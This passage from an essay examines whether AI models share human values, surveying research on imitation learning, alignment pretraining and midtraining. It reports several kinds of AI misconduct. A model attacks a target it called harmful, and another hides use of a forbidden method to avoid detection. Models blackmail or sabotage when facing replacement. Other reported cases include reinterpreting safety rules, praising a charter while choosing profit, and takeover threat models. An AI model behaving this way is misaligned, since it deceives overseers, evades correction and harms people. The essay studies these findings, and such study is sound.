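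As with the farm model's unread log, whether the attack was a failure of the state behind "This would harm a real person" depends on whether training kept that state because it won raters' approval or because it steered the model away from harming people. The model behaves the same way in both cases, so a teleosemanticist can't tell from the gap between its words and actions alone whether it lacks the value or has it and fails to act on it.

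A functionalist can learn more from the gap, because a connection to action is part of the causal role of the letter-writer's judgement. But that connection can fail in several ways. The state might be inactive during the task, as when the letter-writer shops in a hurry and doesn't think about hens. It might be active but outweighed, as when she is short of money. Or it might be active but have no influence at all on the model's actions, like the islanders' knowledge of which acts are "vorn". Only the last would clearly show that the model didn't share her judgement.

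In many runs, the model's written reasoning didn't mention harm, which suggests that the state was often inactive, though the reasoning may leave out things that affected the model's choice. Researchers could check by measuring the state during the attack and strengthening it, as Anthropic's researchers did with "desperate". If strengthening it slightly stopped the attacks, that would show the state could already affect what the model did.

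An interpretationist has to find beliefs and desires that explain both Mythos 5's answers and its attacks. If we suppose that it cares about strangers, we can predict its answers well but not its attacks. We do better overall if we suppose that it wants to complete its task and answer questions correctly. However, Mythos 5 also made bad arguments that its target was simulated, and a system that didn't mind harming people would have no need to persuade itself of that. These arguments are some evidence of a weak aversion to harm, unless training just rewarded reasoning that sounded acceptable.

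The interpretation also depends on who holds the values. The answers and the attacks came from separate continuations of the same summary. If values belong to threads, one thread said that the attack would be harmful and another carried it out, so neither acted against a value it had stated. Snoswell and colleagues make a related point. They find the disconnect between moral understanding and behaviour unsurprising because language models aren't integrated individuals. If values belong to the network, the same holder recognised the harm in one continuation and did not avoid it in the other.

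## Is training AI to imitate people a way to align it?

Training AI to imitate people could align it even if philosophers never agree on whether it shares anyone's values. A farmer who hires a stockman wants him to treat her hens as a decent stockman would, and she doesn't usually ask what makes his concern for them genuine. If a model imitated a decent stockman well enough, she might not need to ask about its concern either.

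### Why a good imitator might be safe

In *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, Cohen and Hutter argue that an advanced AI system trained to imitate people probably won't take over the world and let humanity go extinct. Nobody has ever gained total control over humanity, and very few people would let everyone die if they did. A system that did both would therefore be an extremely poor imitation of a person, and an advanced system trained to imitate people will probably imitate them well.

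The argument concerns only what the model does, not what its internal states represent, so it would apply even if those states represented nothing except tokens.

Cohen and Hutter then answer six arguments for the opposite conclusion. One, from the AI researcher David Krueger, starts from the idea that "do X as well as possible" is often a simpler rule than "do X as a person would". Suppose a model learns from the records of a farm where every order happened to be the best one for the hens' health. The simplest description of those records might be "keep the hens as healthy as possible". If the model ran a farm by that rule, it might try to take control of everything that could threaten the hens, including people, as the surest way to protect them.

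Cohen and Hutter reply that a predictor has to fit all its training data. The idea that people act perfectly on hen farms but like ordinary people everywhere else would be oddly complicated. Nobody could build a data set of perfect actions, because people generally can't tell which actions are perfect. No farmer has ever seized the world's grain supply to guarantee enough feed, so the records contradict the rule if "as well as possible" includes steps like that, and the rule isn't dangerous if the phrase means only careful, competent farming. Krueger's argument works only if the phrase has the harmless meaning during training and the dangerous one afterwards.

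Records can be strong evidence against the optimising rule, as an invented example shows. Suppose both rules predict 990 of 1,000 orders equally well, and in the other ten the farmer did something sensible but not ideal. The human rule gives each of those ten orders a probability of 0.5, and the optimising rule gives each 0.01. The records are then 50¹⁰, or about 10¹⁷, times as probable under the human rule. If each bit saved in describing a rule doubles its initial odds, the optimising rule's description would have to be at least 57 bits shorter for that rule to be the more probable one.

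All this assumes that the model stays accurate in new situations. Pretraining lowers the average error on texts that people have already written, but a model that runs a farm helps create the situations it has to handle next. One strange order leads to a strange delivery, and soon the model is continuing a record unlike any a farmer has produced. If each order had a 1 in 10,000 chance of being one that no farmer would place, the model's training score would barely change, but the chance of at least one such order in 10,000 would be about 63%.

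Cohen and Hutter could answer that taking over the world requires a long series of skilful actions, which random mistakes wouldn't produce. This seems right, so inaccuracy is more likely to cause limited harm, such as hurting some hens, than to end humanity. A consistent error would be more dangerous. They consider a model containing an agent that imitates people during training so that it can act differently later. They argue that training would gradually weaken such an agent because it contributes nothing to the predictions, but they admit that the argument isn't conclusive and depends on how the network is built.

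Even if the argument succeeds, it rules out only extinction and not other harms, because a perfect imitation of a cruel stockman would be cruel. The argument also covers only imitation. Cohen and Hutter contrast imitation with reinforcement learning for long-term planning, which aims to make a system as competent as possible rather than as human-like as possible. Today's assistants have been trained in both ways.

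### Norms absorbed from text

Cosmos Institute's *Alignment By Default?*, a 2026 essay, is optimistic about these assistants too. It accepts, as a point of logic, the philosopher Nick Bostrom's "orthogonality thesis", that almost any level of intelligence could go with almost any final goal. But it finds the thesis misleading about language models, because a model that predicts text well has to learn how people promise, accuse, justify and make excuses. If one character tells another "You promised to feed the hens", the model should predict an apology or an excuse. Pretraining therefore leaves a model with a "normative prior", a rough sense of what counts as help, harm or a reasonable answer, and later training selects from what is already there.

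On this view, models inherit human vices as well. The essay describes how Anthropic's model Mythos sometimes used a forbidden method to find an answer, then solved the problem again in a permitted way to avoid detection. It compares this behaviour to that of overstretched employees and suggests similar remedies, such as clearer instructions and closer review. The comparison is apt, but it makes the theory hard to test because both good and bad behaviour count as human.

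The essay acknowledges this problem and describes two findings that would count against its claim. The first is that changing a prompt's framing does not affect how human-like a base model's behaviour is. The claim passes this test too easily, because any competent text predictor responds to framing. The second is that developers can align a system just as readily without any human text, demonstrations or ratings. This is a real test, but the claim could pass it even if human text only made alignment easier.

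The essay also considers the objection that an actor who can play both a saint and a villain isn't a saint. It replies that a model which has learned the whole range of human conduct has absorbed the structure that makes later training work. This reply addresses how easy the model is to train. An actor who already knows how saints behave can learn to play one more quickly, but might still stop behaving like one when the play ends.

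Later training also changes how well a model imitates. In a March 2026 comparison cited in the essay, base models predicted people's choices in repeated games better than their further-trained versions did, by a ratio of nearly 10 to 1. The further-trained versions did better in one-off games. According to the essay, this suggests that later training narrows the range of human behaviour in a model. If so, Cohen and Hutter's argument applies less directly to the assistant than to the base model it came from.

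### What more reinforcement might do

Byrnes agrees that imitation explains why current models are mostly nice, but expects the effect to fade. In human writing, people who behave nicely usually stay nice when circumstances change. According to *Foom & Doom 2*, pretraining copies this pattern into the model, along with plenty of grumpy and incoherent behaviour. Feedback training then removes much of the grumpiness and incoherence, but it doesn't change the ratio of lasting niceness to treacherous niceness, which ends when betrayal would benefit the model. Task reinforcement rewards success however the model achieves it, and Byrnes expects it to increase the treacherous share.

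Byrnes illustrates this with a diagram that has no measurements behind it. As an invented example, suppose 40% of a base model's behaviour is lastingly nice, 2% is treacherous and 58% is neither. If feedback training removes the 58%, the remaining behaviour is about 95% nice and 5% treacherous, still a ratio of 20 to 1. If task reinforcement then cuts the ratio to 5 to 1, about 17% of the behaviour is treacherous.

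Byrnes's own figures are also guesses. When a current model does something skilful, he says 99% of the explanation is that people would do the same in similar circumstances, and 1% is later training. He bases this split on partly invented success rates for a hard mathematical problem, and says it may stop holding as models get more reinforcement training on tasks.

Byrnes's evidence that niceness is already eroding is partly users' reports that reasoning models lie and cheat more than earlier ones. He thinks developers can reduce the damage by fixing training tasks that a model can pass by cheating, but doubts that they can eliminate it. An experiment in OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (2026) gives some evidence against his forecast. The researchers trained models about the size of the company's o4-mini on mathematics, coding and other reasoning tasks, with no safety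 training. As reinforcement learning went on, the models' scores improved on every chat-based test of alignment except one about blackmail. But Byrnes worries most about what a model does when cheating would help it finish a task, which chat tests mostly don't measure.

In *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* (2026), Byrnes extends the forecast to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. He thinks a system can accomplish impressive things only by imitating people who can, or by searching for actions that achieve its goals. He doesn't expect imitation to take a system far beyond human knowledge, so he thinks either language models will remain imitators and another kind of AI will overtake them, or developers will turn them into systems that search for effective actions. Either way, he expects the superintelligence to be ruthless unless somebody learns to build in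 something like human social instincts.

A commenter on the post objects that people invent new things and have social instincts, so a very good imitator of people would too. Byrnes replies by imagining millions of models sealed in a box for the equivalent of thousands of years. To make progress, they would need a way to decide which new ideas to keep, and he thinks it would have to depend on which ideas achieved results. In his scenario, the influence of human text would fade over the centuries. His reply assumes that the models would judge results without human-like concern for one another, which is what the commenter questions.

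### Whether strange motives can be safe

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares think that current methods don't produce human-like motives. Carlsmith's *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* (November 2025) summarizes the argument of their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. In his summary, training leaves a system with a tangle of strange drives that happened to earn high rewards. Such a system would most want a world that people would find worthless, and a superintelligent one could take over and create that world.

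Suppose a model's "cruelty" state tracked a mixture of injury, blame and a certain kind of story. A system driven to reduce that mixture would protect hens quite well on an ordinary farm, but with unlimited power it might reduce the mixture further by getting rid of everyone who could tell the story.

Carlsmith has doubts about the first step. Natural selection couldn't make our ancestors want to spread their genes as such, because they had no concept of genes. A language model, by contrast, learns what people mean by "honesty" and "harm" very early in its training, so those concepts can shape its motives. When models have misbehaved, it has mostly been for reasons people can recognise, such as finishing the task. But a system can understand a concept without caring about it, and Carlsmith thinks future systems could plausibly still have strange motives.

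Carlsmith's main reply is that strange motives matter less than Yudkowsky and Soares think. A system that will reshape the world in pursuit of a long-term goal needs exactly the right goal. But developers can aim instead for systems that follow instructions and refuse to seize power. This leaves more room for error, because the system only has to reject certain actions. He compares such a system to software that recognises cats, which may rely on cues that people don't use and make mistakes that people wouldn't, but still be reliable enough for practical use. Similarly, a farm model might have very odd reasons for never locking the farmer out of her accounts, but those reasons don't matter as long as it refuses in every dangerous situation it actually meets.

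Carlsmith acknowledges weaknesses in this plan. A system that refuses some actions but also has a long-term goal may look for the nearest action it doesn't refuse. For instance, it might leave the farmer's password alone but persuade her to sign the accounts over. Strange motives also make it harder to predict how a refusal will carry over to a new case. Carlsmith, who was about to join Anthropic when he wrote the essay, says it would be extremely dangerous to rely on such motives in systems smarter than people.

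A model can't refuse a harmful action if it doesn't notice the harm. For this reason, Khamassi, Nahon and Chatila (2024), in *Strong and weak alignment of large language models with human values*, distinguish weak alignment from strong. A weakly aligned system gives acceptable answers without understanding the value at stake, which can be enough for privacy if developers can list the data it must not disclose. A strongly aligned system must understand what human values are, reason about people's intentions and represent the effects of actions. Khamassi et al. think a value like dignity requires strong alignment because nobody can list everything that violates it. On a farm, a system needs only weak alignment to apply a legal minimum cage size, but may need strong alignment to recognize a hen's distress in a new kind of housing.

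In Khamassi and colleagues' tests, chatbots from 2023 and 2024 explained dignity well when asked, but mostly overlooked it when a scenario only implied it. Those systems are long out of date, but the distinction between explaining a value and recognizing it in a situation is still useful. Even strong alignment isn't enough for safety, because a system with all three abilities it requires could still rank values differently from us or, like a good confidence trickster, intend to do harm. The researchers also note that a system needn't understand values the way people do, and that copying people isn't always desirable, since people have often reserved dignity for their own ethnic group.

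### Changing what the model imitates

If models pick up norms from text, developers could try to change those norms by changing the text. Much of what people have written about AI describes machines that deceive or rebel, and a model that learns to write as an AI assistant might learn to behave like those machines. To test this, *Alignment Pretraining* trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, varying only the text about AI. It then gave each base model situations in which an AI could, for instance, deceive people or gain power, and had it choose between an acceptable action and an unacceptable one. The table shows how often the models chose the unacceptable action.

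| Text about AI in training | Questions with matching documents | Other questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Most text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about badly behaved AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% |

The added documents made up only about 1% of the training text. The difference remained after the models received the same training on example answers and preferences. When the models were prompted to be helpful, harmless and honest, the model trained on documents about well-behaved AI chose the bad action 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the one trained on ordinary text. Adding good examples worked better than removing bad ones, perhaps because the good examples showed an AI considering the bad option and rejecting it.

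These effects are large, but the test is narrow. A model that has read thousands of documents in which an AI assistant does the right thing can pick the right option by predicting what such an assistant would do. The researchers describe the test as measuring how a model predicts an AI assistant will behave. The researchers also used models too small for long tasks and didn't use task reinforcement.

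OpenAI's experiment filled some of these gaps. Before reasoning training, the researchers trained one model on 230,000 of the same project's documents about well-behaved AI, another on the same number about badly behaved AI, and a third on neither. On the original multiple-choice questions, the three models still differed in the expected order, though by less. On a wider set of chat tests, the first two mostly scored about the same, and at least as well as the third. On tasks that involved using tools, the models did not differ significantly on average. OpenAI suggests that the documents may have helped by making alignment a more prominent topic, regardless of how the AI in them behaved.

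Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026), in *Alignment midtraining for animals*, tried the method on a value close to the letter-writer's. "Midtraining" here means training a model on documents after pretraining and before it learns to act as an assistant. They compared a model trained on about 3,000 documents favourable to animals with one trained on questions and compassionate answers. Another model marked their answers to 26 questions about animal welfare, and the model trained on documents scored 77%, compared with 40% for the one trained on questions and answers. The advantage disappeared after 5,000 further training examples unrelated to animals.

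The comparison was uneven because the documents contained about 27 times as many relevant tokens as the answers. The documents also described organisations that became more efficient and innovative by considering animals' welfare, but never said that anyone ought to care about animals. A model could learn from this that treating animals well benefits organisations. To find out whether it had learned anything more, the researchers would need cases where cramped cages were cheaper even in the long run.

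*Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (Baines, Bostock and colleagues, 2026) used such a conflict in a task where models chose one of five ships for a trading run. The researchers trained one model first on 190 million tokens of text about dispatchers who follow a charter of rules, then on 8,192 examples in which the best ship under the charter was also the most profitable. When these were later different ships, the model followed the charter 90% of the time. The researchers then repeated the training but replaced 164 of the examples (2%) with ones in which the dispatcher chose profit over the charter. The resulting model followed the charter only 13% of the time, but in conversation it still endorsed the charter about as often as before.

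Those 164 examples, 2% of the total, were the only ones that distinguished between the two motives, since the other 8,028 fitted both. The effect also worked in the other direction. A model that had read about profit-seeking dispatchers chose profit 92% of the time, but only 46% after training on the same number of charter-following examples. The documents seem to have determined which motive the model acted on only as long as later examples fitted both.

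Reinforcement also weakened the charter's influence. In one version, Baines and colleagues rewarded a model for choices that fitted both motives and let it reason in writing first. It often discussed the charter, sometimes quoting it, but then chose the profitable ship.

### Teaching the reasons

Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) describes the character the company wants its model Claude to have, and mostly gives reasons for Claude's values and behavior instead of listing rules. Anthropic expects Claude to reason with human concepts because it learned from human text. The company thinks some human-like qualities may be desirable, and the constitution encourages human-like values. But because training may have left Claude with flawed values, the constitution also calls for restraint much like Carlsmith's. When aims conflict, Claude should generally give priority to not undermining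 appropriate human oversight.

Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026), in *Model Spec Midtraining*, show why reasons might matter. They trained two models on the same conversations, in which an assistant preferred some cheeses to others, such as cream cheese to Brie. Before that, they trained one model on documents that attributed these preferences to a belief in affordable things, and the other on documents that attributed them to a fondness for America. The first model went on to prefer cheaper art and transport, and the second took more pro-American positions on politics and culture. The cheese preferences were consistent with either value, so the earlier documents determined which one each model learned.

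The researchers also tested models as email assistants facing replacement, much as in Anthropic's blackmail test. Before this training, one model, Qwen2.5-32B, took a harmful action in 68% of cases. Training it on good example answers with written reasoning reduced this to 48%. Training it first on documents about the principles, and then on example answers, reduced it to 5%. In another comparison, the same model with a bare set of rules reinterpreted its own safety rules to justify harm in 20% of cases. Adding more detailed rules cut this to 12%, and adding explanations cut it to 2%. Similarly, a farm model trained on the reasons for a minimum cage size should be less likely to argue that the rule doesn't apply to a new design.

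*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) reports similar results for Anthropic's own models. In invented scenarios that gave Claude Sonnet 4 a reason to blackmail, sabotage or frame someone, it did so 22% of the time. Training on examples in which an assistant declined to do such things in similar scenarios lowered the rate only to 15%. When the examples also included the assistant's ethical reasoning, the rate fell to about 3%. Training on a much smaller set of conversations, in which the assistant advised users about their own dilemmas, worked at least as well. This last result is better evidence that the model learned something general, because it was trained on giving advice but tested on its own actions.

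In another experiment, documents about the constitution and stories about admirable AIs lowered the rate of blackmail from 65% to 19%. The benefits of training on constitution documents lasted through reinforcement learning. This may not conflict with the results from OpenAI and from Baines and colleagues, because the rewards differed. Kutasov and colleagues rewarded harmlessness, while OpenAI rewarded correct answers in mathematics and coding, and Baines and colleagues rewarded choices that suited both motives. So the evidence for lasting effects comes from a case where the later rewards supported the value. Kutasov and colleagues don't claim that their methods would stop a model from learning to cheat if its training tasks rewarded cheating.

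Two findings suggest that a model can learn about a character without fully adopting it. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more in one scenario when the researchers gave it a name other than Claude. And after training on the constitution, models gave different answers when asked what Claude thinks and what they themselves think. In 2026, a Google DeepMind team saw a related gap when it trained Gemini 3 Flash on documents about desirable traits. Early versions could list the traits but didn't reliably show them in conversation. The team also found that a model can generalize too broadly from examples. After training on many examples in which the assistant sensibly asked for clarification, a model asked for it even when the question was "What is 1+1?"

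### What each theory would count as success

The ship dispatcher praises its charter but chooses profit. A teleosemanticist would look at what training rewarded. Training on the documents rewarded the model for predicting text about the charter, and the only examples that separated following the charter from seeking profit rewarded it for choosing profit. Its states may therefore have the function of making it praise the charter while ignoring it. A functionalist would say that the model's idea of the charter is still linked to other ideas but has lost most of its influence on action. An interpretationist would predict the dispatcher best by supposing that it usually wants profit and knows how to talk about rules.

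All three would be disappointed in this model, but they would look for different things in a better one:

| Theory | What counts as success | Likely failure in new situations | Favoured test or training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teleosemantics | Training kept a state because it spared hens from harm | The state keeps doing what earned rewards, such as pleasing raters, when this no longer helps hens | Reward fewer actual injuries, and include cases where injuries, words and ratings come apart |
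| Functionalism | Signs of suffering activate a state that changes the model's orders as well as its sentences | The state stays inactive during a long task, or is active but has no effect on the orders | Strengthen and suppress the state while the model orders cages, and train on varied tasks that involve action |
| Interpretationism | Concern for hens predicts what the model does better than any rival explanation, even when kindness is costly | A different character takes over, or the model turns out to have cared about something else, such as passing inspections | Create situations where rival explanations predict different orders, and train one stable character that understands the reasons for its values |
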